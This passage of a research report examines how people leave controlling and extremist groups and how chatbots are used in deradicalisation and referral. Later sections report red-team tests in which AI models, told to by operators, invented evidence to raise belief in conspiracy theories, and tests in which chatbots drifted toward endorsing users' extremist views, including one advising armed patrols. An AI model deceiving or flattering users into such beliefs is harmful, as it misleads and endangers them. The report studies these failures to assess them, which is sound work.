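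Good evidence supports this account of how people join. *Early Intervention with Violent and Racist Youth Groups* (2013) reports that most adolescents who enter racist groups are not racists beforehand and usually adopt the ideology after joining. The University of Oslo describes "followers" who want friendship or protection and gradually take on a group's views to be accepted, but also "ideologists" who come for the politics. *What Makes People Join Conspiracy Communities?* (2020) compared people who later joined online conspiracy communities with people who did not, and found that social factors partly explained who joined.

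If belonging also sustains the belief, a chatbot might weaken Ruth's faith by refuting the teacher, and the people in the house might restore it within days. But a belief that someone adopted for the sake of company can later keep them in the group by itself. Ruth came to the meditation class because people were kind to her, and she now stays partly because she thinks leaving causes car accidents.

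Accounts by people who left do not settle the order either. *Why they leave* (2017) analysed 87 autobiographies by people involved in terrorist groups, who cited disappointment with the group itself or burnout as reasons for leaving more often than a loss of belief. Still, losing faith in the ideology played a role in 29% of decisions to leave, according to Peace Science Digest's *Reasons for Leaving Terrorist Organizations*. Dalgaard-Nielsen's review of case studies also describes once dedicated extremists who left because the militant story stopped making sense to them, either gradually or after one dramatic experience. *The Cognitive Science of Extremist Ideologies Online* (2021) suggests that disenchantment with a group's explanations may be central to leaving when the group exists mainly online. If so, a debunking dialogue has the best chance with members of online groups, who do not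 have to move out of a shared home to leave.

Of the six former Jehovah's Witnesses in *Grieving the Living*, some had doubts before they left and others still believed when they were expelled. Sue experienced both. Elders expelled her at 25, days after her wedding, because they considered the marriage adulterous. She still believed everything and returned within about a year, but resigned two years later because she had stopped believing. Jo expected the world to end in 1975, grew suspicious when it did not, and walked out 18 years later. Joanne still believed when elders expelled her in 2013 and meant to go back, but came to hate the religion because of the shunning. Grendele and colleagues also interviewed people who had wanted to stay when elders expelled them. One of them, Tom, had parked outside an elder's house at five in the morning, waiting to confess.

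These cases involve expulsion rather than a choice to leave, so they don't prove that leaving generally causes people to stop believing. They do show that belief can outlast membership and draw people back. Another of the six, Sophie, tried five times to regain her membership and gave up only after researching the religion. Only some of the 15 former neo-Nazis in *Assessing the impact of public disengagement from the extreme right on deradicalization* (Mattsson and Johansson, 2020) had given up the beliefs. Former members in *Being in-between* felt that they would be killed for criticising the ideology of a group they had left. Evidence against a group's beliefs may therefore be as useful to someone who has left as to someone still in the group, because it can remove a reason to go back.

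Nearly all of this evidence comes from people who left, and they may remember their doubts as more decisive than they were. To find out how often doubt leads to leaving, researchers would also need to study people who doubted and stayed. Grendele's doctoral thesis includes some of these "physically in, mentally out" Jehovah's Witnesses, but they belong to a group of only 12 interviewees that also includes former elders.

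### Volunteers and members

The volunteers in *Just the Facts* were better educated and less religious than Americans in general. About 56% had a degree, compared with 36% of adults aged 25 and over, and 45% were Christian, compared with 62%. These differences may not matter much, because the effect did not vary reliably with education or religiosity. But the second experiment excluded 483 people, nearly a quarter of those who started, for using a mobile device, and Ruth can only get online with her phone.

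The larger difference is that current members, unlike survey volunteers, often cannot speak freely. If Ruth suspected her answers might get back to the house, she could refuse to take part, or rate the teacher at 100 whatever she thought. Researchers would then record a failure even if the conversation had weakened her belief. She might also lower her rating honestly, then confess on Thursday, and her housemates might persuade her to believe again. A second rating taken straight after the conversation would miss that. A fair test would need to let her answer without anyone in the house finding out, and to ask her some months later whom she had talked to and where she was living.

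## Has conversational AI been used with people in or leaving such groups?

Nobody has yet given someone like Ruth a private conversation with a chatbot and checked months later where she was living. But several organisations have built or planned chatbots for former militants, for worried relatives and for people who show signs of extremism online. Some survivors of abuse have also reached a helpline through ChatGPT, although nobody planned this.

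### Aldous

In 2025, 52 former members of Islamic State and two Southeast Asian jihadist groups, Jemaah Islamiyah and Jamaah Ansharut Daulah, took part in a trial of a chatbot called Aldous. They lived in Indonesia and the Philippines, attended local rehabilitation programmes, and could write to Aldous on WhatsApp or Facebook Messenger. Priyank Mathur, a former intelligence officer at the US Department of Homeland Security, founded Mythos Labs, the company that makes Aldous. According to his speaker profile from GIFCT, a counter-terrorism forum for technology companies, he also co-wrote the department's first strategy for countering violent extremism.

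Aldous talks with each user about the ideas and feelings that drew them into the group, mainly to get them to disengage from violence. It also generates a psychological profile and an analysis of the user's overall risk, which practitioners use in their own work with that person. Because the same conversation serves as both counselling and assessment, the results are hard to interpret.

Champion, who once worked in France as a mediator with people convicted of terrorism, obtained Mythos Labs' figures by interviewing its executives. According to these figures, 61% of the former militants showed lower risk after three months, and none showed higher risk. Of the practitioners who used Aldous, 92% said its assessments helped them give more effective and better targeted advice. Mythos Labs also reports that the conversations moved users from violent fantasies towards constructive goals, and from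 self-blame towards self-compassion.

### How much the 61% can show

Champion attributes the 61% to internal data and does not say who scored the risk. Practitioners may have scored it, or Aldous may have, since it already produces risk analyses. If Aldous did, the program that encouraged a user to talk about work instead of revenge would also have given the user a better score for doing so, and the scoring would not be independent.

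Champion mentions no comparison group either. The users were already in rehabilitation programmes, so human staff were probably working with them during the same three months. Such work can be effective without a chatbot. IPAC's *An Indonesian Deradicalisation Program that Works* (2024) describes a unit of Indonesia's counter-terrorism police that apparently changed the minds of four imprisoned leaders who supported Islamic State. Some of the 61% would presumably have improved with the programme alone, but without a comparison group nobody can tell how many.

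It is a little odd that nobody's risk rose. Over three months, some of 52 former militants might be expected to lose a job, quarrel with their family or run into old comrades, and any rough scale will give a few people worse scores by chance. Perhaps the scale had very few steps, or mostly recorded what people chose to say. Even if the scores were accurate, finding no increases among 52 people is compatible with a true rate of about one in 18.

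Champion does not say what total the 80% who "chose to speak" with Aldous are a share of. If they are a share of the 52, about 42 people talked to it, and the 61% may refer to those 42 or to an even smaller number who kept going for three months. If the 52 are the people who talked, 65 had the offer. The second reading fits the arithmetic better, since 52 is exactly 80% of 65, while 41 and 42 people out of 52 come to 79% and 81%, but the company may have rounded. On either reading, about one person in five did not talk to Aldous, and these were probably not a random fifth, because people with something to hide had the best reason to stay away.

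A proper trial of Aldous could be fairly small if it compared risk scores instead of counting new offences. Suppose 40% of people in an ordinary programme would have a lower score after three months, and Aldous raises this to 61%. With the same formula and 80% power as in the reoffending example, the trial would need about 85 people in each arm, or 170 in all. If Mythos Labs had given Aldous to only half of its 52 users and 61% of them had improved, it could have reliably detected a benefit only if about a quarter or fewer of the other half improved.

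The assessors would also need to interview people without knowing who had used the chatbot. Mythos Labs plans to work with local authorities to expand to other regions. If places are limited at first, it could assign them at random and compare the people who start early with those still waiting.

### "As if he were my friend"

Mythos Labs says users often praised Aldous for being accessible and empathetic. A user who had fought for Islamic State described chatting with Aldous during rests "as if he were my friend". Another liked getting clear answers immediately. The company selected these comments, but they are believable because Aldous is always available and former militants may have few people to talk to in the evening.

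However, programme administrators would see whatever users wrote to Aldous, and users knew this. This is more honest than the covert meetings some exit counsellors arranged, or the messages in Counter Conversations, whose senders explained the project only if asked. But consent also requires that a person can refuse without being worse off for it. Someone just out of prison may need the programme's help to find work, or want a good report from its staff, and may wonder how a refusal will look. Some people did not talk to Aldous, so refusing was possible, but Champion does not say whether it had any consequences.

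Consent can also weaken over time. A user who agrees to monitoring in the first week may have stopped thinking about it by the tenth, when the chatbot feels like a friend. Champion warns of the "ELIZA effect", people's tendency to credit a program with human understanding or empathy, which can lead to attachment and even dependence. ICCT's *The Radicalization (and Counter-radicalization) Potential of Artificial Intelligence* warns that the effect may speed up a lonely person's radicalisation, but argues that the qualities behind it also make AI unusually good at countering radicalisation. With Aldous, the effect may make people more willing to talk, but also make them forget who is reading.

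Other users will remember that the administrators can read their messages, and will write with that in mind. Champion says some may deliberately conceal their beliefs, while others may just learn what an institution expects. A user who has learned what the staff like to read may send much the same messages as one who has given up violence. A mentor could also notice whether the person turns up for work and who is waiting outside afterwards, but Aldous has little besides the messages. Champion concludes that judging such cases needs "a human touch".

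Some people still speak openly in monitored chats, though. *On Path to Rehab Small Community of Ex-Indonesian Militants Bonds Via WhatsApp* (Ayuningtyas, 2019) describes a chat group started by Joko Tri Harmonto, who had gone to prison for helping to assemble explosives for the 2002 Bali bombings. Its members included five corrections officers and 35 people who had served sentences for terrorism. The officer who monitored the messages said that some members still occasionally exchanged radical views. The former militants could also get to know other people trying to rebuild their lives, which a private chat with Aldous does not offer.

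Staff have good reason to monitor some of these conversations, since a user might describe plans for an attack or suicide, but they could step in without reading everything. EXIT-Deutschland acts only on its clients' instructions unless the law requires it to report a crime. A chatbot could work on similar terms, with a short list of what staff will see and a promise to keep the rest private. Practitioners would lose some of the detail that 92% of them found useful, but users might speak more honestly.

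Privacy also matters because other people might read the messages. Champion notes that systems holding such sensitive information are exposed to cyberattacks and leaks. Former comrades could learn from a stolen transcript that someone has defected and what that person has said about them. For Ruth, the greater risk is that a housemate picks up her phone and reads the messages, which no privacy policy can prevent.

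### A French chatbot for worried families

CAPRI, a French centre that works to prevent radicalisation, has built its chatbot mainly for relatives. It opened in 2015 as a listening service for families who feared that someone close to them, often a child, was becoming radicalised. Its educators and psychologists try to get the family talking again, because a complete break could push the person further towards the movement. Exit counsellors prepare relatives for much the same reason.

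To build the chatbot, CAPRI used anonymised data from requests it had received over the years, along with research, official guides and teaching materials. If a mother writes that her son has stopped seeing his old friends and now condemns the music he used to play, the chatbot can give her information and refer her to a service, but it does not diagnose the son. Any situation that needs professional assessment goes to a human.

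CAPRI told Champion that about 50 people use the chatbot each month and that about ten of them (20%) need help. Many of the others want information about something they find ambiguous or hard to understand. About 60% of the people who cause concern are linked to jihadist ideology, and a growing share of requests concern the far right.

This sorting could save a small staff a lot of time, but the figures do not show how accurate it is. CAPRI keeps the conversations anonymous to protect users' trust, which makes it hard to find out whether a family followed the advice. A wrong answer may falsely reassure a father, who then waits another six months, or alarm him into accusing his daughter of joining a cult or a terrorist movement. That accusation may drive her away, as Ruth's sister drove Ruth away by talking of fraud.

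Still, CAPRI's chatbot raises fewer problems of consent than Aldous does. Its users sought help themselves, and they do not depend on the people who run it. The relatives they describe have not agreed to be discussed, but the same is true when a family calls a counsellor. Ruth's sister might have found a similar chatbot useful before the first argument, when she could not have justified paying Ryan and Kelly for an assessment.

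### What practitioners want from chatbots

*The Exploration of Dialogue-Based AI Interventions in P/CVE* (Blasiak, 2026) reports on workshops and interviews from 2025 in which people who work in prevention explained what they would want from conversational AI. (P/CVE stands for preventing and countering violent extremism.) Blasiak is a researcher at Vienna's technical university who works with organisations in violence prevention, youth work and deradicalisation. The participants all agreed that chatbots should make human relationships easier to form and should not replace them. They also warned against covert or pushy use, which people might experience as manipulation or surveillance.

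The practitioners' unanimity is somewhat weaker evidence than it would be elsewhere, because they have an obvious interest in not being replaced and Blasiak does not say how many took part. But their argument is a serious one. Leaving a militant group usually means rebuilding ties with family, friends and institutions, and Champion agrees with them that automated systems cannot do that. A chatbot might help someone rehearse a difficult phone call to a brother, but repairing the relationship also depends on the brother.

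The practitioners were particularly worried about trust. They thought one badly timed message, or the discovery that a supposed person was a chatbot, could permanently end someone's willingness to seek help. In the experiment with opponents of COVID-19 vaccines, belief fell further when people took the model for a human, but the study did not measure whether participants would ever trust a helper again after learning the truth. A service that needs people to come back would be taking a much bigger risk with the same deception.

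Practitioners said their field has no shared approach to early contact, assessment, or deciding when a case needs more serious attention. They therefore could not give a programmer a clear set of rules, and two experienced youth workers might disagree about when a chatbot should bring in a human. Participants in Germany also described regional differences, with the far right increasingly online and international in some western regions but still rooted in local groups in the east.

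Some participants also feared that chatbots built on data and norms from rich Western countries would impose foreign values. This concern may apply to Aldous, whose founder came from American counter-terrorism and whose users are in Southeast Asia. Blasiak also argues that chatbots should be confined to low-risk work at an early stage. RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, similarly expects chatbots in Indonesia to help with early intervention and referrals but not to change beliefs instantly.

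Aldous does not fit that advice, because its users had already belonged to terrorist organisations. Mythos Labs could reply that these users were in programmes with human staff and need someone to talk to at least as much as a curious teenager does. That seems a reasonable defence of letting them use Aldous, but it is a weaker defence of letting its risk analyses influence how staff treat them, because nobody has published a test of those analyses.

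Blasiak expects chatbots to be most useful as a link between the internet, where many people first encounter extremist ideas, and in-person services. Existing online methods, such as an advertisement that leads to a helpline, often get only a click. A conversation with a chatbot could last long enough for someone to ask what would happen if they rang the helpline. Chatbots have helped people seek mental health support, but Blasiak says using them this way is largely untested in work on extremism.

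### The ThroughLine plan

ThroughLine, a small New Zealand company founded by former youth worker Elliot Taylor, wants to build a link of this kind into ordinary chatbots for people who show signs of violent extremism. It already works for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. When one of their chatbots detects signs that a user may be at risk of self-harm, domestic violence or an eating disorder, it sends the user to ThroughLine, which finds a suitable human service nearby. The company constantly checks its list of 1,600 helplines in 180 countries.

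The new tool would probably combine a specially trained chatbot with referrals to mental health services. The Christchurch Call, an initiative against online extremism begun after the 2019 attack in that city, would advise on it. Galen Lamphere-Englund, who represents the initiative, hopes to offer it to gaming forum moderators and parents as well.

Early news reports made the plan sound more advanced than it was. On 2 April 2026, Reuters' *Crisis contractor for OpenAI, Anthropic eyes a move to combat extremism* said that ChatGPT users with extremist tendencies "will be directed" to the new support. A later version in Free Malaysia Today, under the same title, changed this to "could be directed in the future". The later wording better fits the facts reported in both versions. That April, ThroughLine was testing the technology and still discussing the partnership with the Christchurch Call,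 and there was no release date. OpenAI confirmed that it works with ThroughLine but would not comment further.

In February 2026 the Canadian government threatened to intervene after OpenAI revealed that it had banned a person who later carried out a deadly school shooting, and that it had not told the authorities. Such threats give AI companies a strong motive to act, and one obvious response is to end more conversations sooner. Taylor argues that this can leave a person in crisis with no support and nobody aware of what happened. Research from New York University's Stern Center, cited by Reuters, also found that stricter moderation had led militant sympathisers to move to less regulated services such as Telegram.

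The plan depends on recognising the right people, and Blasiak reports that software is not good at this. False alarms are common, and most systems classify posts instead of people. As an invented example, suppose that 100 of a million users are moving towards violence, and that a system catches 90 of them while wrongly flagging only 1% of everyone else. It would wrongly flag about 10,000 people, so fewer than one in 100 flagged users would be moving towards violence. Any search for something this rare has the same problem.

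What happens after a flag therefore matters a great deal. Most of the 10,000 would lose little if a chatbot offered them a helpline they did not need, but they could lose much more if it reported them to the police. ThroughLine had not decided whether the tool might alert authorities about dangerous users, although Taylor said it would consider whether an alert could make someone's behaviour worse. Users would need to know whether they could be reported before they started talking, because a person who asks ChatGPT about a violent manifesto has not joined a rehabilitation programme and may not expect the conversation to be shared outside the app.

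The tool would also work only on services that choose to use it. When Dukić and colleagues tested how chatbots responded to users drifting towards extremism, the vast majority of high-risk responses came from one chatbot, Arya, made by Gab.ai. A referral system in ChatGPT would not reach people talking to Arya. The researcher Henry Fraser, who called the idea good and necessary, told Reuters that its success may depend on follow-up and on the quality of the services people are referred to.

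### Survivors who arrive from ChatGPT

Some people already reach human services through general-purpose chatbots. Gabrielle Shaw, chief executive of Britain's National Association for People Abused in Childhood (NAPAC), has said that some callers to its support line now say ChatGPT referred them after they had been using it for "therapy and exploration". Shaw was discussing a rise in reports of organised and ritual abuse, which can involve sexual violence, neglect and psychological control, with rituals meant to terrify victims or keep them quiet.

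Many outlets have carried this story, all based on one Guardian report. They include eWeek's *ChatGPT as a First Step in Reporting Organised and Ritual Abuse* (2026) and NDTV's *ChatGPT linked to rise in cases of satanic organised ritual abuse*. NAPAC recorded 36,700 calls over nine years, of which 1,310, or about 3.6%, mentioned organised and ritual abuse. Shaw described a sustained rise over 18 months, and said referrals from ChatGPT had appeared in the last six to 12 months of that period. The retellings don't give the number of callers who mentioned ChatGPT, so their share of the rise can't be calculated.

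Survivors of this kind of abuse may find it easier to tell a chatbot than a person, because they often expect not to be believed. Some have kept silent for decades. Richard Fewkes, who directs a British police programme on child abuse, said the ritual elements can sound "fantastical", which makes the accounts easier to dismiss. Such elements have been acknowledged in only 14 British criminal cases since 1982. In 2025 NAPAC and Fewkes's programme published a research review by the psychologist Elly Hanson, and a briefing to help police investigate.

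Others worry that chatbots are helping to create some of these accounts. *AI Therapy, the Return of Ritual Abuse Narratives, and the Shadow*, an article on the Pagan news site The Wild Hunt, recalls the "Satanic Panic" of the 1980s and 1990s, when widespread claims about secret devil-worshipping networks led some people to discriminate against Pagans. The article warns that chatbots tend to affirm what users tell them. If someone with a vague and frightening memory asks whether it could have been a ritual, a chatbot may say yes and supply details. The person could then ring a helpline with a more definite story than before.

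A rise in calls fits both explanations. Some callers may be describing real abuse for the first time, others may have picked up part of their account in conversation with ChatGPT, and a single caller could have done both. Researchers could compare how often independent evidence supports the accounts of callers who came through ChatGPT and those of other callers. Until they do, a chatbot would do best to let people describe what happened in their own words, avoid suggesting details, and tell them who can help. This would serve survivors well and do the least harm if a memory is wrong.

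The referrals are better supported than the explanation for the rise, because helplines in other countries have noticed them too. Better Internet for Kids' *Latest helpline trends quarter 4 2025* covers 32 European helplines, which received just under 15,000 contacts about online problems between October and December. Many callers said an AI tool, particularly ChatGPT, had pointed them to the helpline. Most contacts came from people aged 11 to 18, and cyberbullying was the most common reason, so few probably involved a controlling group. Many helplines also noticed that people had used AI to write their messages, which may have helped those who did not know how to begin.

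Helplines, however, only hear from people who contact them. InDaily's *Child abuse reported to AI chat bots before SA parents* (2026) reports Adelaide University research that found young people tell chatbots about child abuse more than they tell parents, teachers or police. Some may later tell an adult, and others may tell no one else because they feel they have already told someone. To find out which is more common, researchers would have to follow people from their first conversation with a chatbot instead of counting those who eventually ring a helpline.

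A chatbot also needs services to refer people to. A British adult who describes childhood abuse can ring NAPAC, but Ruth needs a place to stay, an income and someone who understands the house she is leaving. According to Humanists UK's *MPs call on Government to fund support for people leaving high-control religious* (2026), British MPs asked in November 2026 for public funding for this kind of specialist help. If no such service has room for Ruth, the chatbot can give her a list of general charities, and she may well go back to talking to it.

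## Can the same persuasive power draw people into extreme beliefs?

A debunking dialogue works largely because a model can answer someone's own reasons with many relevant facts, and hardly anyone can check those facts during the conversation. A model that invents facts might talk people into a conspiracy theory as easily as out of one. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments with 3,996 American adults, reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. The team includes the three researchers who introduced the debunking dialogue.

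### Arguing for the conspiracy

Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people whose rating was between 25 and 75, because firm believers and firm sceptics differ in too many other ways for a fair comparison. They randomly assigned each person to a model instructed to argue either for or against the theory. In three of the four experiments, the instructions also allowed the model to invent evidence. Participants typically sent four or five messages, and the median conversation lasted about five to ten minutes, depending on the experiment.

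The first experiment used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with its safeguards removed. Belief started at 55 on average. It rose by 13.6 points among people who heard the case for their theory and fell by 12.1 among those who heard the case against it. The difference in size could easily be due to chance. The second experiment used the ordinary GPT-4o, with its safeguards in place. When told to argue for the conspiracy theory, it did so in 97% of conversations, as often as the version without safeguards. It raised belief by 11.9 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.9 when it argued against it.

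One participant in the second experiment began at 49 on the claim that the government spreads "chemtrails" from aircraft to control behaviour. The model agreed and made up evidence. The participant became bolder, wrote that "we need to stand up to people in power", and finished at 99.

Few people moved that far, and those who did were more likely to have heard arguments against their theory. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the model argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. The misleading model persuaded many people that the theory might have some truth to it, while the debunking model persuaded a smaller number to give it up almost completely.

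People also seemed to like the misleading AI better. In the first experiment, they gave it 6.2 out of 10 for telling them new things, compared with 5.1 for the debunking AI. They also rated its arguments stronger and found it more collaborative, and their trust in AI rose slightly more after talking to it. They considered the two about equally unbiased. Costello and colleagues suggest this was because participants had chosen theories they half believed, so the misleading AI agreed with them while the debunking AI challenged them. Ratings were similar in the second experiment. However, the same paper reports that ratings favoured the debunking AI when the researchers combined all four experiments, and it doesn't explain the contradiction. The preference for the misleading AI is therefore less certain than its effect on belief.

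People who trusted AI more at the outset shifted their views further in both directions, while frequent users of AI were more resistant. Political views, religiosity and age made no reliable difference. If Ruth trusts chatbots, she will probably be easier to help and easier to mislead.

These participants resemble Ruth in her first weeks at the meditation class more than Ruth after two years in the house. In those first weeks she was undecided about the teacher, and an AI that argued in the teacher's favor might have convinced her sooner. But the experiments measured only what people believed, and Ruth joined mainly because people were kind to her.

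### Undoing the damage

The researchers could not ethically leave people with a false belief they had planted, so everyone who had heard the case for a conspiracy read a notice that the AI might have used false information. They then talked to a new instance of the model, which had the transcript and instructions to rebut each false claim. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its original level. In the second, it fell by 15.4 points, to 3.2 points below that level. The participant whose belief in chemtrails had reached 99 ended at 10.

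This is reassuring, because a few minutes with a misleading AI need not leave a lasting belief. But the conditions for correcting the belief were unusually good. The correction came at once, from a model with access to exactly what the first one had claimed, and the researchers admitted the deception. Participants gave their last rating straight afterwards, so the study can't show whether any of the false belief returned later. When someone has spent months with a misleading chatbot at home, nobody will notify them of the deception, and a worried sister who tries to help will not have the transcript.

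### Telling the model to be truthful

In the third experiment, the researchers no longer allowed the ordinary GPT-4o to invent evidence and told it to always use accurate and truthful arguments. Its arguments against conspiracy theories lowered belief by 11.0 points, about as much as before, but its arguments for them raised belief by only 4.6 points, compared with 11.9 in the second experiment.

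There were two reasons for the drop. In about 15% of the conversations in which the model was supposed to promote the theory, it didn't, and belief fell by 14.4 points. In these conversations it often began with accurate facts and ended up arguing the other side. In the rest it argued for the theory, but with about 64% of its earlier effect. Costello and colleagues attribute the improvement largely to the model's failure to follow instructions, but judging by their figures, weaker arguments seem to have mattered at least as much. If every conversation had kept 64% of the earlier effect, belief would have risen by about 7.6 points, so weaker arguments account for roughly four of the seven points lost and the failure to follow instructions for the other three.

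A second AI system with web access checked the claims. The share of supporting claims that it judged clearly false fell from 22.8% in the second experiment to 5.9% in the third. But a model can also mislead people with true statements by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out the context, which the researchers call paltering. In the first two experiments, even the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims raised belief by 10.7 and 11.5 points. Ruth's teacher may be paltering too. If the student who left last spring really had a car accident, a fact-checker would find nothing to correct, but the teacher still misleads the others by bringing it up whenever somebody talks about leaving.

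Instructing a chatbot to be truthful is easy and worthwhile, but anyone who wants it to promote a doctrine can leave that instruction out.

### Four newer models

In the fourth experiment, the researchers randomly assigned people to one of four more advanced models with their developers' normal safety settings. The instructions again allowed the models to invent evidence. The table shows what happened when the researchers told each model to argue for the conspiracy theory.

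| Model | Conversations in which it did so | Supporting claims judged false | Average change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 41% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 89% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 4% | −14.0 |

The first three also argued effectively against conspiracy theories, lowering belief by 17 to 25 points. When told to promote a theory, GPT-5.2 refused in 15.6% of conversations and argued against the theory in another 62.5%. So a powerful model can resist this kind of instruction most of the time, although GPT-5.2 still complied in about one conversation in five. The other three developers had either not tried to build in this resistance or not succeeded.

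A model may also promote a group, not just a theory, when told to. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro, an earlier model, produced arguments that were both empathic and coercive when researchers told it to persuade a user to join Islamic State. The test measures whether a model attempts persuasion, not whether anyone would be persuaded.

### What people would say in public

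Participants in the fourth experiment also wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it, though they did not publish anything. After hearing the case against the theory, the share who would post in its favour fell by 24 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22. The case for the theory had much less effect. Willingness to post in its favour rose by about nine points after conversations with either Claude or Grok, and neither increase was statistically clear.

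The difference remained among people whose private belief had not moved in the direction the AI argued for. Costello and colleagues think people are more careful in public because sharing something false could damage their reputation. This caution is good news for social media, but it may not hold inside a controlling group. Ruth's housemates admire devotion and treat doubt as something to confess. If an AI strengthened her faith, she could share that at the Thursday meeting, but she would have reason to hide any doubts it raised.

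### Ten chatbots and two analysts

Most people talk to chatbots that nobody has told to mislead them. The danger with these is that a user brings up an extreme idea and the chatbot goes along with it. Dukić and colleagues at ISD tested this in ten systems: six widely used general-purpose chatbots (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, DeepSeek and Meta's assistant), three companion chatbots (Character.ai, Replika and Nomi), and Arya, which belongs to Gab, a social network popular with the far right.

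Two analysts posed as users. Each held separate conversations with every system about antisemitism, misogyny and hatred of migrants. On each subject they played someone curious with a grievance, then a convinced extremist, then an extremist who wanted to act. This produced 180 conversations of ten prompts each, for a total of 1,800 answers. The first two prompts were fixed. For the rest, the analysts followed a loose script and could write their own prompts to press a chatbot where its answers seemed weak.

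Both analysts coded every answer, including those from each other's conversations. They first classified the answer, using categories that ranged from refuting the idea and offering detailed guidance, through presenting several viewpoints or changing the subject, to agreeing uncritically and encouraging the user to go further. Then they scored its risk from 1 to 5. Suppose a user writes that women have ruined the country and men should cut themselves off from them. An answer that clearly rejects the premise scores 1, and a sympathetic one with only vague limits scores 2. Accepting part of the "us against them" story scores 3, clearly endorsing the hostility scores 4, and supporting or assisting harm scores 5.

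The nine mainstream systems averaged 1.7, and 54 of their 1,620 answers (one in 30) scored 4 or more. Arya averaged 4.2, and 162 of its 180 answers scored 4 or more. Tech and Social Cohesion's *Inside the Chatbot Extremism Loop* quotes Arya telling a user worried about crime by migrants to "arm your household now" and form "a patrol group of trusted White men". ISD nevertheless found that none of the ten systems encouraged violence and that even Arya stressed legal means, but this seems generous to Arya, given its advice to buy guns and organise patrols.

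The risk may extend beyond people who seek out a fringe chatbot. Arya's rate of high-risk answers was about 27 times the mainstream rate, so mainstream systems would produce more of them in total if they had more than 27 times as many conversations of this kind. That seems quite possible, since hundreds of millions of people use mainstream chatbots. *Could Chatbots Seduce Us into Extremism?* (Allen, 2025) reports that Jonathan Hall, Britain's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, presented an annual report whose theme was AI in July 2025. Dukić and colleagues cite his view that mainstream systems may pose a greater risk than chatbots built by terrorists.

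The most common problem was support for conspiracy theories, which appeared in 56% of the high-risk answers. A quarter of them directed users to fringe or extremist groups or encouraged them to start one. Most of these came from Arya, but nine came from mainstream systems, eight of them in conversations about misogyny. Some answers encouraged men to build a separate society or named online communities and influencers they could follow. A chatbot can therefore introduce a lonely person to a controlling group as well as reinforce the group's ideas.

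### Did the chatbots give way?

Average risk in the mainstream systems rose from 1.6 at the first answer to 2.1 at the tenth. Nomi's score rose most, by 1.5 points from 1.4. In one conversation it initially defended feminism, but by the tenth answer it wrote, "I will no longer defend feminism." Replika's score rose by 0.8, DeepSeek's by 0.5 and ChatGPT's by 0.3.

Dukić and colleagues suggest that a chatbot's early objections may have less influence as a conversation gets longer, or that developers have trained it to go along with what users want. The rise may also have occurred because the analysts pushed harder, since they could improvise after the second prompt and were looking for weaknesses. Real users push as well, so the rise still matters, but it does not show that ten turns of ordinary conversation would have the same effect. The average at the end was still in the "low risk" range.

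The systems did not become noticeably more cautious when the user came closer to acting. Average risk was 1.8 with the curious user, 1.6 with the convinced extremist and 1.7 with the user who wanted to act. Nine mainstream answers to this last user treated violence uncritically.

ISD also found that companions were riskier than general-purpose chatbots, averaging 2.0 compared with 1.5. The three companions gave a third of all mainstream answers but 33 of the 54 high-risk ones. Nomi produced 22 of those 33. Replika produced six and Character.ai five, both fewer than the 14 from Gemini, a general-purpose chatbot. ISD had also set up the companions' characters to be loyal, "edgy" and "judgement-free", which may have made them more likely to agree. The result is a good reason to examine companions closely, but three products are too few to show what companions in general are like.

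Warmth was not the main problem. A chatbot can tell an angry man that his loneliness sounds painful without agreeing that women caused it. ChatGPT acknowledged the user's feelings in 43% of its answers and gave no high-risk answers, while Nomi acknowledged them in only 16%. Across all ten systems, answers that offered a counterargument were much more likely to include sympathy than answers that encouraged the user to go further.

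Claude did best. Its average score was 1.1, it gave no high-risk answers, and its scores did not rise during conversations. It was the only system that consistently calmed conversations down. It recognised when a series of questions was heading towards extremism, suggested constructive things to do, and raised the idea of having a difficult conversation with someone the user trusted.

Yet a closely related Claude model promoted conspiracy theories in 97% of conversations when Costello and colleagues told it to, and it raised belief more than any other model they tested. Grok also did well in ISD's test, averaging 1.3, but almost always complied when told to promote conspiracy theories. These results are compatible because nobody in ISD's test had told the models to support the user's extreme ideas, while Costello and colleagues gave them hidden instructions, of the kind an operator writes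 before a conversation starts, to argue for the participant's theory. ISD's results are the better guide if Ruth opens an ordinary chatbot on her own phone, where it could question the teacher's claims. The experiments are the better guide if the teacher sets up a chatbot to answer students' questions, since the same model could then defend those claims.

### The Elevate benchmark

The Christchurch Call Foundation, which supports the initiative advising ThroughLine, has developed a standard test for this kind of conversation with Digital Public Square, a non-profit. Windeler and Rice describe the test, called Elevate, in *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?* The developers write scenarios based on what real extremists say online. A panel then checks whether the scenarios are realistic, and its members include people who work with those leaving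 extremist groups. A simulated user talks to the chatbot for several turns, and human and AI judges score the conversation. The developers measure the AI judges against the experts' scores.

Jankowicz (2026), in *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?*, interviewed Mackenzie Rice of the foundation after her team had tested 11 chatbots. Rice said that earlier safety work had focused on whether AI could help someone plan an attack or write propaganda. Elevate looks at an earlier stage, when the wish to cause harm is still developing. In some scenarios the user wants information, and the chatbot has to recognise when to refuse or give only a partial answer. In others the user has a grievance, and the chatbot has to respond without making their ideology more extreme.

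A chatbot fails a scenario when most of the judges decide it has failed. Rice's team did not require a unanimous verdict because the experts disagreed about where harm begins. The majority vote gives a clear result but does not settle that disagreement. Exit counsellors faced a similar problem when relatives and members could not agree on whether a group was harmful. Jankowicz asked how the test separates someone on a path to violence from someone just venting. Rice acknowledged that the team had not got it perfect the first time, but argued that avoiding the discussion would be more dangerous than getting some of the boundaries wrong.

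### From bad answers to changed people

ISD's analysts were not in danger of becoming extremists, and Elevate's simulated users have no beliefs to change. Both tests show what a chatbot might tell someone at risk, but not what that person would then believe or do. An answer that scores 4 could leave a reader unmoved or even put them off, while one that scores 2 could strongly affect someone who reads it every night.

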